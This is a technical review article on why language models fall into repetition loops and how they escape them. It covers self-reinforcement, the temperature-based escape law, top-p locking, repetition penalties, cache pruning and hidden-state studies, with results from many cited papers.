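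Later in the same response, the student fell into another loop while listing sets of three digits. When the teacher continued from that point, it looped too, in all five greedy runs. The teacher may have learning errors of its own, or the many repeated mistakes in the context may have affected it. A stronger model helps less once a loop is under way, because each repetition tends to make the next more likely. In *Mismatch Matters*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher text in which its student was already looping, and the teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases under greedy decoding.

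Models often return repeatedly to a failed line of reasoning, not just in this one response. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined failed solutions to AIME 2025 problems and counted those that repeatedly resumed from a point the model had already ruled out. Under greedy decoding, this happened in 83% of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's failures and 52% of a 7-billion-parameter model's. With top-p sampling, the figures were 48% and 38%. Randomness removed only part of the problem, unlike in the second graph experiment.

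The words that start loops also only loosely fit the idea of an easy step back. In an early version of its LFM2.5-2.6B model, Liquid AI found that "Alternatively" began 3.2% of loops and "Wait" 2.6%. Both words often introduce a fresh start. But the most common first token was "the", at 11.4%, and it can't be used to tell what kind of step follows.

Stronger models also get stuck more as tasks get harder. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) tests whether models can plan a route through a network of linked pages. A loop means returning to a page already visited. Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of easy tasks and recovered from 62% of those loops. On hard tasks, it recovered from only 10% of loops, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, recovered from 12%.

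The graph experiments show that each mechanism can cause loops by itself, but not what share of real loops each one causes. At the root of a star graph, the options are single tokens with known probabilities. In a real solution, the same step can be worded in many ways, so nobody can list the options or count how many the model confuses. The close comparison of student and teacher covers only two responses by one small model. The difference between hard and easy problems could also come from the length of the attempts, since a longer attempt gives the model more chances to enter a loop and more earlier mistakes to build on. A hard step also doesn't explain why some Phi-4 models got stuck after finding the answer.

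### What a higher temperature leaves unsolved

Raising the temperature makes the model less likely to take the easy step back, but it does not help the model identify the right step, as the example with five indistinguishable candidates shows.

| Temperature | Step back | Right step | One of the four wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 42% |
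| 1 | 30% | 14% | 56% |

Even at infinite temperature, the right step would get only one-sixth of the probability, because there are six options. The model escapes the loop but uses many tokens on wrong steps.

Pipis and colleagues measured this cost on the graph with long arms, with training walks that sometimes explored wrong arms. At temperature 1, the trained model's walks averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. The model reached the goal within the token limit 72% of the time, while a perfect learner would almost always reach it. In the second experiment, where the learning errors were small, the trained model averaged 29.6 tokens, compared with 29.9 for a perfect learner. Raising the temperature therefore works well enough for small errors but not for large ones. The OpenThinker3 students resemble the first case, because they still wrote much longer answers than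 their teacher at temperatures where loops had largely disappeared.

Other ways of suppressing repetition have the same limitation. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) edited models internally to reduce word-for-word repetition. On difficult factual questions, the larger models often corrected themselves endlessly instead, and one spent thousands of tokens on the title of a television episode. The paper concludes that "suppressing repetition cannot supply a missing fact".

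Pipis and colleagues therefore recommend changes to training. One is to add short hints to a teacher's solutions where the student's loss is high, so that the right step becomes easier to learn. They have not tested this. Another is to train on solutions that favour untried options whenever they return to an earlier decision. This removed loops under greedy decoding in the second graph experiment but has not been tested on real reasoning.

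There is some evidence that training can reduce looping. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning and found that rewarding individual steps led to a looping rate of 26.5% on AIME 2025, compared with 48.1% under an earlier rubric-based method. The paper counts a response as looping if it repeats headings or paragraphs or contains more than 20 self-correction phrases, so part of the drop may reflect less frequent self-correction rather than fewer endless loops.

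## Why repetition loops persist and how they end

A loop strengthens itself because each copy of a sentence in the context makes the model more likely to write another. After "I love oranges. I love", for example, the model can copy "oranges" instead of having to guess the next word from "I love" alone. Holtzman and colleagues observed this feedback earlier, and Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured it systematically in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a transformer with 750 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, gave it texts made of one sentence repeated up to 100 times, and recorded the probability of every token at every repetition.

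The test used 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. In all three groups, a single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. Further copies raised the average probability until it levelled off. The probability rose faster and further for sentences that started with a higher probability. Greedy decoding produces such sentences, which helps explain why it loops so often.

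Only 0.02% of the sentences in the training articles repeat the one before, so the model had almost no examples of sentence repetition to learn from. But names and set phrases often recur in articles, and a model that learns to copy those may also copy whole sentences.

In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) repeated the test on eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, using up to 200 copies. They express the results as *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 for a probability of 50% and 2.2 for 90%. After 200 copies, the log-odds of a typical token ranged from 6 in Llama-3.2-3B to 18 in Gemma-2-9B, so the chance of generating a different token was about 1 in 400 for Llama and 1 in 66 million for Gemma.

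### How attention copies earlier text

A transformer reads earlier tokens through many *attention heads*, each of which gives some tokens more weight than others. An *induction head* copies the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives the example "the cat sat on the mat. The cat". The head finds the earlier "cat", attends to the token that followed it and makes "sat" more likely. Once the model has written "sat", the head can do the same for "on". In a loop, every token has an earlier match, and each repetition adds another.

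Induction heads probably explain only part of the repetition. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a theory in which these heads dominate the logits and suppress other heads' contributions. It also describes a second mechanism, in which attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as newlines. This mechanism appears very early in training and needs no copying circuit, and the repetition continues even when the prompt contains nothing to copy.

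*Repetition Neurons* (2024) looked for individual neurons that become active when text repeats. In Gemma-2B, these neurons were most common in the same layers as the induction heads, but Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B showed no clear match. When *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) artificially activated features associated with repetition, GPT-2 small repeated itself much more, while Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B were less affected. Switching off induction heads could make models worse at learning a task from examples in the prompt, because they use these heads for that too. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) examines this trade-off.

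Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *LoopGuard* that once a loop is under way, some attention heads concentrate on a short stretch at the end of the text. In many models, attention scores depend on the distance between two tokens, not on their absolute positions. If the text repeats every 20 tokens, each new token therefore has nearly the same surroundings as the token 20 places earlier, so the attention scores and the prediction are also nearly the same.

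The paper also cites the *KV cache* as a cause. This cache stores the attention vectors of earlier tokens so that they don't have to be recomputed. A complete cache cannot be a separate cause, since recomputing the vectors would give the same text. A cache with limited room can make looping worse if it keeps the tokens that have received the most attention, because in a loop those are the repeated ones. On one set of prompts designed to cause loops, a cache of this kind raised the looping rate of Qwen3-1.7B from 93.5% to 99.8%. The high starting rate left little room for an increase.

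### The chance of leaving a loop

While a model sampling from the full distribution stays in a loop, its context is fully determined, because each repetition adds another copy of the same sentence. The logits at each step are therefore fixed, and a single greedy run is enough to calculate the chance of leaving the loop at any temperature. Farid uses this to derive a law of escape.

If the token that continues the loop has a logit gap of Δ over a rival, then at temperature T the rival's probability is e^(−Δ/T) times as large. Let S be the sum of this factor over all rivals. The chance of leaving the loop at this step is S/(1 + S). At low temperatures, S is small and the closest rival contributes most of it, so the chance is approximately

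e^(−Δ/T).

With a gap of 2, the chance is about 12% at temperature 1, 1.8% at 0.5 and 0.03% at 0.25. It depends on temperature in the same way as the rate of a chemical reaction under the Arrhenius law, with the gap in place of the energy barrier that the reaction has to cross.

A loop usually has many tokens, and the chance of leaving it during one full cycle is about m · e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is now the smallest gap in the cycle and m is the number of positions where a rival token comes that close. How long the loop lasts therefore depends mainly on the token with the smallest gap.

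Self-reinforcement widens the gap with each cycle, and how the gap grows determines whether the loop can last forever. A loop has some chance of never ending only if the sum of the probabilities of leaving it over all future cycles is finite. The same condition determined whether a run could remain free of errors forever. Farid works out three cases, where c is the cycle number.

| Growth of the gap | Chance of leaving in cycle c | Can the loop last forever? |
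|---|---|---|
| Linear: Δ₁ + b(c − 1) | Shrinks by a factor of e^(−b/T) each cycle | Possibly, at any temperature |
| Logarithmic: Δ₁ + γ ln c | Shrinks in proportion to c^(−γ/T) | Possibly, but only if T is below γ |
| Up to a ceiling Δ∞ | Settles at a fixed positive value | No, but the average wait grows like e^(Δ∞/T) |

For example, if the gap starts at 2 and grows by 1 per cycle, with a single rival and a temperature of 0.5, the chances of leaving in successive cycles are about 1.8%, 0.25%, 0.03% and so on. They add up to about 2.1%, so the model has a 98% chance of never getting out. If the gap instead stops growing at 5, the model always gets out eventually, but it takes about 22,000 cycles on average.

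### Gaps measured in GPT-2 and Pythia

To find out which case applies, Farid had GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M continue 40 short prompts for 320 tokens each under greedy decoding. For each model, 37 of the 40 runs ended in a loop, typically of 22 or 23 tokens. In GPT-2, the median smallest gap rose from 0.36 in the second cycle to 2.33 in the sixth and 3.63 in the twentieth.

A curve with a ceiling fitted best for 21 of 36 loops in GPT-2 and 26 of 37 in Pythia. The median ceilings were 4.2 and 3.6, respectively. The remaining loops fitted a logarithmic or linear curve better, but a run of 320 tokens contains too few cycles to show whether such growth would continue.

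There was little need to test the escape law, because it follows from the softmax. The experiment also shows how the gap grows and the time scale that results. The median loop in GPT-2 had an 89% chance of lasting until the end of the run at a temperature of 0.31, and a 6% chance at 0.75.

These temperatures depend on how long the run is. Once the gap has reached its ceiling Δ, the chance r of leaving is the same in every cycle, and the chance of staying for N cycles is (1 − r)^N, or about e^(−rN). This equals one half when rN = ln 2. Substituting m · e^(−Δ/T) for r and solving for T gives the temperature at which half of all such loops survive:

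T ≈ Δ / ln(mN / ln 2).

With Δ = 5 and m = 1, the result is about 1.0 for 100 cycles and 0.52 for 10,000. A temperature of 0.8 would therefore leave most of these loops running after 100 cycles but end practically all of them within 10,000. For a 20-token sentence, however, 10,000 cycles are 200,000 tokens of repetition.

In the measurements, the half-survival temperature fell from 0.67 for one cycle to 0.40 for 1,024 cycles in GPT-2, and from 0.62 to 0.37 in Pythia. Farid calculated the longer horizons by assuming that the last recorded cycle would keep repeating. The formula predicts the shape of the decline, but with the measured gaps and m = 1 it gives temperatures almost 40% too high. At a temperature of 0.5, the loop can end through many competing tokens besides the closest rival.

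Larger models were harder to free. Farid compared four Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order.

| Parameters | Median ceiling of the gap | Temperature at which half of loops survive 16 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 160 million | 3.6 | 0.48 |
| 410 million | 4.5 | 0.59 |
| 1 billion | 4.8 | 0.64 |

### When top-p sampling removes the exit

Under full sampling, every token has a nonzero probability, so a loop with a ceiling always ends eventually. Truncation can make the chance of leaving the loop exactly zero. If the token that continues the loop has a probability of at least p, top-p sampling removes every other token. Chen and Wang call such a position *locked* and prove that, for p above one half, this is the only way a position can lock under top-p. A loop can't be escaped once all its positions are locked and stay locked.

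In the earlier loop with a gap of 5, at temperature 1 and with a single rival, the repeated token has a probability of 99.3% and the rival 0.7%. Full sampling would end about half of these loops within 100 cycles. A top-p cut of 0.9 removes the rival, and if the repeated token is at least as probable at every other position, the loop never ends. To bring the rival back, the temperature would have to be above 5/ln 9, or about 2.3, at which ordinary text would become incoherent.

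Even that works only if the software applies the temperature before the cut. By default, llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, makes the cut first, so the temperature has no effect on which positions are locked. If the temperature is applied first, a low temperature makes locking easier. At a temperature of 0.7, a top-p cut of 0.9 locks any token whose original probability is at least 82.3%.

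Locks form quickly in practice. In the test with repeated passages, half of the sentences were locked at every position after 5 to 71 copies, depending on the model. By the end of the test, 71% to 100% of the passages in each model were locked with a top-p cutoff of 0.9, and none were locked with full sampling.

Removing the cut would prevent few loops, however. Chen and Wang asked models for structured output such as tables, lists and JSON (a text format for data records), with a limit of 3,000 tokens. With its recommended settings, Qwen3-4B looped until the limit in 59 of 360 outputs. When it sampled from all tokens at the same temperature of 0.6, it did so in 53. A loop with a very small chance of ending in each cycle will usually outlast 3,000 tokens.

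### Limits of repetition penalties

A *repetition penalty* lowers the logits of tokens that have already appeared. In the example, the repeated token has log-odds of 5, and a top-p cut of 0.9 locks any token above 2.2. If the rival has not appeared before, only the repeated token is penalized. A penalty of 2 then lowers its log-odds to 3, so it stays locked. A penalty of 3 lowers them to 2, which gives the rival a 12% chance per cycle.

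Any penalty with an upper limit therefore fails once the loop's next token scores far enough above the alternatives. A *presence penalty* subtracts the same amount however often a token has occurred. With a presence penalty of 1, at least 77% of the passages stayed locked in ten of the eleven models. A *frequency penalty* subtracts more with every occurrence, so it eventually breaks any lock if it counts occurrences over the whole text. By default, llama.cpp counts only over the last 64 tokens, so there this penalty has an upper limit too.

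A penalty that counts words over the whole text also penalises words that the answer needs. With a frequency penalty of 0.1 over 4,096 tokens, few loops ran to the limit in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share of requested items that the model produced fell from 66% to 43%.

DRY ("Don't Repeat Yourself") is a more selective penalty. It grows exponentially with the number of consecutive tokens that would match earlier text if the next token were added. To protect formatting, DRY restarts this count at every newline, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. Structured output is full of these characters, so the count stays low. If the longest stretch between two of them is six tokens, the penalty cannot exceed 4.3, but with eight tokens it can reach 13.1. Accordingly, 61% of locked passages with stretches of six tokens stayed locked under DRY, compared with only 0.2% of those with eight. In tests on six models,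 all 199 loops that occurred under DRY had stretches of at most seven tokens.

Chen and Wang propose penalising a continuation according to how many times it has followed the same 24 tokens, regardless of formatting. This *count term* also grows exponentially. They tested it both alongside DRY's penalty and in place of it. The first two results columns below cover 1,800 structured outputs by five models, and the last two cover Qwen3-4B alone.

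| Penalty | Outputs with a loop | Outputs looping to the limit | Correct on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems | Successful verbatim copying, out of 160 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the defaults | 348 | 319 | 83.0% | 126 |
| DRY | 167 | 150 | 68.8% | 29 |
| DRY and count term | 34 | 0 | 69.4% | 18 |
| Count term alone | 92 | 1 | 83.2% | 76 |

DRY causes errors in mathematics because derivations have to repeat expressions. In one solution, Qwen3-4B correctly derived (a + 5)(b + 2) and then gave (a + 5)(a + 2) as its answer. Using the count term alone avoids this problem, but it still interferes when a user wants something repeated. No penalty based on the text alone can distinguish a loop from repetition that the user asked for.

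Ending the loops also improved task completion only slightly. With DRY and the count term, no loop reached the limit, but Qwen3-4B produced just 38% of the items that the structured prompts requested, compared with 34% at its default settings.

### Text that remains repetitive after the loop

Farid tried three ways of controlling GPT-2 during generation. When a loop appears, the first method calculates the temperature that gives the model a 90% chance of leaving it, and applies that temperature for one cycle. At a base temperature of 0.3, this reduced the share of outputs that ended in a loop from 68% to 6%. But 94% of the outputs were still repetitive, meaning that they reused more four-token sequences than 95% of human passages do.

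The second method deletes the loop back to its first token, forbids that token at that position and samples again. At a temperature of 0.5, it removed every exact loop, but 91% of the outputs were still repetitive. The third method adjusts the temperature after each token according to how repetitive and how surprising the recent text is. Between 21% and 83% of its outputs were coherent, depending on the starting temperature. With the temperature fixed at 0.8, 82% of outputs were coherent.

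Farid's explanation is that all three methods change the randomness, but the context sustains the loop. This fits the first method well, because a brief rise in temperature gets the model out of one loop but leaves the copies in the context, where they make further repetition more likely. It fits the second less well, because deleting the loop does change the context. The low temperature is a likelier cause in that case, since the model returns to the same settings that led it into the loop.

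LoopGuard changes what the model can attend to by removing repeated text from the cache. It does this when low variety, high redundancy and a run of very confident predictions persist, and it keeps the first 32 tokens, a thin sample of the older text and some of the recent text. Xu, Wu and colleagues tested it under greedy decoding on prompts designed to cause loops. In Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, the rate of looping fell from 93.5–100% to 1.3–2.7%. Timing was important, since pruning the cache all the time still left 80% of the outputs looping.

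The outputs were also much more varied, but the study did not check whether they fulfilled the prompts. Its definition of a loop uses the same thresholds for variety and redundancy that trigger LoopGuard, which favours the method. On a separate test of answering questions from long documents, LoopGuard scored 53.6 and an unmodified cache scored 50.5, so the pruning did no harm there. Neither study compares editing the cache with choosing a better temperature.

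Training can weaken self-reinforcement. Xu, Liu and colleagues continued training their model partly on artificial texts that repeat one sentence many times. Their method, DITTO, penalises the model unless each token's probability falls to a set fraction of its value in the previous copy. With a fraction of one half, a token with a probability of 40% in one copy should have 20% in the next. This reduced repetition without making the model worse at predicting normal text. Because the artificial texts repeat whole sentences, the model can still learn from normal text that names and phrases often recur.

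### From small models to larger ones

Self-reinforcement is the most general result, since it appeared in all the models tested, from 70 million to 9 billion parameters. The ceiling is less certain. In most of Chen and Wang's models, the log-odds were still rising slowly after 200 copies, so what looks like a ceiling over 20 cycles may be a slowdown. The two measurements are not directly comparable, because Farid tracked the weakest token in each loop, while Chen and Wang tracked a typical one. Whether growth stops or only slows hardly matters for a run with a token limit, because the model can stay in the loop until the run ends in either case.

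Larger models seem less prone to entering repetition loops but harder to get out of them. Xu, Wu and colleagues found that larger models went longer before collapsing into repetition. In Chen and Wang's tests, Qwen3.6-35B looped in 4.5% of outputs and Qwen3-4B in 15.6% on the same prompts, although the two differ in more than size. Farid found that larger models were harder to free once they were looping, but the largest model tested had only a billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the trend continues beyond that size.

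Pythia also may not be typical of models its size. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, gave 17 models random pairs of tokens and repeatedly picked the most likely next token, using only the last two tokens as context. Pythia-160M ended up repeating a single token from 43% of the starting pairs, while GPT-Neo-125M, which was trained on the same collection of text, did so from 5%. A larger GPT-Neo model reached the newline token even more often than Pythia-160M did, but it never stayed there. Models with the same training text and nearly the same size can therefore differ greatly in whether they stay on a repeated token. The result does not show that GPT-Neo loops less in real use, since a prefix of only nine tokens can change the outcome.

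The escape law also applies only to exact repetition, but reasoning models often get stuck without repeating themselves exactly. When Farid gave Qwen3-0.6B 18 school mathematics problems at a temperature of 0.2, none of its answers ended in an exact loop. Instead, the model kept rechecking the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 attempts reached the 1,024-token limit. Without a fixed cycle, there is no single sequence of gaps from which to calculate the chance of escape.

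## Hidden states during drift and looping

A common explanation for both drift and loops is that a model's own text moves its hidden states into regions of representation space that it did not encounter in training. *Controllable AI* (2026) similarly describes exposure bias as a departure from the "ground-truth manifold", the region that real text occupies.

The claim that a model was not trained on its exact input is true of almost every context longer than a few sentences, whether a person or a model wrote it, and models usually handle such contexts. A testable version of the claim is that rollouts produce hidden states that ordinary text rarely or never produces. These hidden states are the vectors in the *residual stream*, the path along which each transformer layer reads a token's vector, adds a contribution and passes the sum to the next layer.

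Hidden states depend only on the tokens in the context. Apart from rounding errors, a transformer computes the same vectors for a passage whether the model or a person wrote it. If a rollout reaches unusual states, something in the text must have caused them, and feeding the same text back to the model will reproduce them.

### Four different measurements

Studies of this question measure four things that are easy to confuse:

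- how far the hidden state has moved from its value at the end of the prompt
- whether a classifier can tell states in a rollout from other states
- whether the states have low *density*, meaning that few states from ordinary text lie near them
- whether the model has stopped working properly

Only a low density of states from ordinary text would show that a region is untrained. Distance from the prompt is not enough, because ordinary text moves the state too. Suppose that on ordinary text each of a state's 4,096 numbers varied independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Two unrelated states would typically be about 91 apart, so a distance of 91 from the prompt would be normal. A state at the centre, where the density is highest, would be only about 64 from either of them.

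A classifier that can tell rollouts from training texts doesn't show that the rollouts are in a low-density region either. Suppose 1% of a model's training texts are recipes and its rollouts always turn into recipes. A classifier that labels every recipe as a rollout would be right about all the rollouts and 99% of the training texts. Yet the rollouts would be in a region that the training data covers well.

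A model does not necessarily fail in a low-density region, since it may generalise to states unlike those that occurred in training. It can also fail in a high-density region, as Serval's altered counter did when it continued from a wrong but ordinary-looking number.

### Distance from the prompt

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, measure drift at step t as

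D(t) = ‖h(t) − h(0)‖,

the straight-line distance between the current top-layer hidden state and that of the last prompt token. They had OPT-2.7B, a small open model, answer questions from three datasets, which gave 27,405 outputs of up to 120 tokens.

The paper reports a test, on one dataset, of how well drift alone identifies the most repetitive quarter of outputs. It gives two AUROC figures for drift, 0.929 and 0.951. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen output from that quarter scores higher than a randomly chosen output from the rest, so 0.5 is chance. Either figure means that drift and repetition were closely related in this model.

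But drift also grew in runs that stayed stable. Across nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, most drift slopes were between 0.08 and 0.14, with no clear relation to size. Marwah and colleagues conclude that larger models drift no less than smaller ones but stay coherent as they drift.

They also combined drift, attention to the prompt and entropy into a "Fatigue Index". The index rose sharply within the first five tokens, before the text could have deteriorated much, so part of the rise probably reflects the normal change from reading a question to writing an answer. The index correlated with repetition at 0.82 to 0.86 over whole outputs, but only at 0.38 to 0.43 when the team used just the first 20 tokens. It is therefore better at detecting repetition than at predicting it. To show that drift is abnormal, a study would need to measure the same distance while the model reads a human-written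 continuation of the same prompt.

Other measures describe the path instead of its distance from the start. Zhang, Dong and Li (2025), in *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models*, computed three for 100-token continuations by six models:

- *continuity*, the average distance between the final-layer states of consecutive tokens
- *clustering*, a score from −1 to 1 for how clearly the states fall into separate groups
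- *persistence*, a topological measure of how long gaps and loops in the cloud of states survive as the scale of the analysis increases

Clustering, the size of jumps between tokens, and persistence were all related to how predictable the text was to another model, GPT-2 XL, after adjusting for the generating model and sampling settings. A clustering score 0.1 higher was associated with about 16% lower perplexity. Larger jumps were associated with higher perplexity and slightly less coherence. Persistence was meant to predict coherence but showed no clear relationship with it.

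The average clustering score was 0.52, which the researchers interpret as a sign of attractors. However, clustering does not depend on the order in which the states occur, so it can show that the states form groups, but not that the process moves towards a group and stays there. Low perplexity is also an ambiguous sign of quality, since repetitive text has it too.

### How often models loop on LoopBench

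Loops are the clearest case of a change in the hidden states. *Circular Reasoning* introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems designed to provoke loops, with 100 problems for each of seven tasks. Three tasks are high-precision arithmetic (square roots, long division and Newton's method for approximating roots). The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, truth-teller puzzles, path planning and logical paradoxes. The instructions require the model to write out every step, and most problems need more than 100 steps.

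A *numerical loop* repeats a group of digits for more than 500 tokens, which is longer than any correct answer requires. A *statement loop* repeats one or more sentences. The open models below ran with a temperature of 0.6, a top-p of 0.9 and a mild repetition penalty.

| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Open, reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
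| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Open, reasoning | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Open, reasoning | 27.8% | 13.4% | 41.2% |
| QwQ-32B | Open, reasoning | 24.3% | 5.8% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Open, reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% | 29.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Open, reasoning | 13.7% | 8.7% | 22.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-base | Open, base | 20.6% | 1.7% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Open, instruction-tuned | 17.9% | 2.9% | 20.8% |
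| DeepSeek-Reasoner | Commercial service | 11.0% | 1.3% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | Commercial service | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | Commercial service | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

No model looped on more than 10% of the AIME 2025 problems, so the high rates reflect the choice of tasks. The paper finds no significant relationship between looping and model size across all models, although larger R1-Distill-Qwen models looped less. The commercial services looped least, but they ran at their providers' default settings, so the comparison with the open models is not exact. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Raising the temperature reduced looping, but numerical loops continued even at a temperature of 1.

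### Hidden states inside a loop

*Circular Reasoning* examines the internal states of two of the models, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. When the text starts to repeat, the entropy of the next-token distribution suddenly falls towards zero and the probability of the most likely token jumps. In normal reasoning, both go up and down irregularly.

The paper also uses *cosine similarity* to compare the hidden state of a token, such as the "But" at the start of a paragraph, with that of the same token one cycle earlier. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. In later cycles, it approached 1.0, and the distance between the two vectors fell almost to zero. The hidden states of matching tokens can therefore nearly return to an earlier state, even though the context in a token loop never can. This is the best evidence that a loop resembles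 a limit cycle inside the network as well as in the text.

Three kinds of classifier distinguished looping hidden states from normal ones with 99.1% to 99.8% accuracy, using the average state over a sentence for statement loops and the state of a single token for numerical loops. Looping is therefore easy to recognise from hidden states, but this does not show that those states lie in a region training did not cover. The comparison was with the models' normal reasoning, not with their training text, and repeated text has many features a classifier can detect. Similarity between cycles does not show that the region has low density either, since a state can recur exactly in a region full of ordinary text.

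Harmless repetition, the kind a task calls for, looks different internally from uncontrolled repetition. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition Through Residual Stream Dynamics*, compared what each layer added to the residual stream at matching positions in successive repetitions. They looked for layers where this contribution changed little, relative to normal output, and stayed steady over the next few layers. They found layers 0 to 3 in uncontrolled repetition and layers 9 to 18 in normal output. Output with harmless repetition followed the normal pattern, so the measure does not just react to repeated words.

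The early attention updates were normal in size. The gap between repeating and normal output was 23% of the limit for normal fluctuation in the first layer and 73% in the second. The early states still influenced the outcome. Replacing selected values in the first layer with those from a matching normal run stopped the repetition in 80% of the repeating outputs, compared with 40% for randomly chosen values. Adding the difference to normal runs damaged the output but did not cause a loop.

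The researchers deliberately provoked the repetition, often with unusual inputs. Part of the early-layer pattern may therefore come from those inputs and may not appear in loops that arise during ordinary reasoning.

### Repeated meaning before repeated words

Statement loops often seem to begin before the text repeats exactly. *Circular Reasoning* represents each sentence by its average final-layer hidden state and sorts the sentences of a looping run into 200 clusters, which turns the run into a path from cluster to cluster. In the published examples, the path starts to circle among the same few clusters while the sentences still differ in wording. Many of these sentences begin with "Wait", "But" or "Maybe".

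The paper describes this as the meaning repeating before the wording does. But the clusters may also capture style, since two hesitant sentences about different ideas could have similar average states. Still, the pattern resembles the Qwen3-0.6B runs in which Farid saw endless rechecking without an exact loop, and it suggests that such runs are internally similar to exact loops in some way.

To turn this into a warning, the paper gives each sentence a score x from a linear classifier trained on looping and normal states. It then keeps a running total S:

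new S = max(0, old S + x − r),

where r is the average score in runs without loops. Suppose r is −0.5 and the scores rise to 0.3. Each sentence then adds 0.8, so the total passes a threshold of 3 at the fourth sentence. A single high score has little effect, and the total never falls below zero. To reduce false alarms further, the method waits until the total has stayed above the threshold for several sentences in a row.

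In tests on eight models, this method gave a warning before 64% to 76% of statement loops. For the loops it detected, the warning came 37 to 51 sentences ahead on average, or about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens. It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of the runs without loops. Without the waiting period, it detected 72% to 86% of the loops, but the false-alarm rate rose to between 40% and 62%.

Some of the early warnings may therefore be coincidences. If about a quarter of normal runs set off the alarm, a similar share of looping runs might have done so even without a real precursor. The method's usefulness also depends on how common loops are. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the method caught 74% of loops and had a 24% false-alarm rate. If these rates held on both benchmarks, about 71% of alarms would be correct on LoopBench, where 45% of the model's answers contained statement loops, but only about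 18% would be correct on AIME 2025, where 7% of answers did.

### Density under ordinary text

Research on detecting machine-written text shows that a language model's hidden states differ when it reads such text rather than human writing. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3 8B read Wikipedia-style texts written by people and by language models. When they plotted the hidden states in two dimensions, the groups overlapped in the first layer but were clearly separate by the sixth. *Steer-to-Detect* (2026) also uses subtle differences in hidden states to detect machine-written text.

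In most middle and later layers, the hidden states of machine text pointed in fewer directions and needed fewer dimensions to describe than those of human text, so scattering into empty space does not explain why these groups separated. The pattern is closer to the recipe example than to a departure from familiar regions, although a narrow group could still be in a sparse region.

*Human Texts Are Outliers* (Zeng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) treats machine text as the normal case and human text as the exception. On one dataset, the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) was 0.30 between two machine texts, 0.47 between two human texts and 1.60 between a machine text and a human one. The vectors came from RoBERTa, a separate model trained to pull different kinds of text apart, so the large gap partly reflects that training. On a second dataset, which contained text altered to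 evade detection, two human texts were on average further apart than a human and a machine text.

These results don't establish what happens in long rollouts, because Llama was given texts from a dataset rather than its own output, and the studies did not track the states over thousands of tokens. The result may also depend on sampling, since entropy rises under full sampling, which might widen the range of states instead of narrowing it.

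The usual way to estimate density is the *Mahalanobis distance*. As *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, the method collects the hidden states of training examples, computes their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and scores a new state h as

(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

This is a squared distance measured in standard deviations, adjusted for correlations. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and an uncorrelated one has a standard deviation of 10, moving 10 units along the first gives a score of 100, while moving 10 units along the second gives 1. A variant also measures the state's distance from a large general collection of web text and subtracts it, so that a state does not count as unusual for the task merely because it is unusual in general.

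The score reliably indicates density only if the ordinary states form a single cluster. *Rainproof* (2022) shows that they can form several. Suppose half of the ordinary states lie near −10 and half near 10. The mean is 0, so a state at 0 gets the lowest possible score even though no ordinary state is near it.

There are better ways to describe the distribution of a network's activations (its internal vectors) than as a single cloud. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) avoids that assumption by training a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic examples, on a language model's activations. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) compares natural activations with synthetic ones. In most layers of most models tested, the growth of a vector's length was enough to tell the two apart almost perfectly. A vector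 can therefore be detectably unnatural, but this test concerns artificial vectors, whereas every state in an unmodified rollout comes from running the network on real tokens.

No published study appears to have directly compared hidden states in long rollouts with the density of hidden states on training text. The closest is *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), which applies Mahalanobis distances to hidden states averaged over a generated answer. It fits the distances to each task's training examples rather than to the language model's training text, and the averaging hides any change over the course of the answer. The claim that repeated generation moves hidden states into regions not covered by the training text is therefore plausible but unproven.

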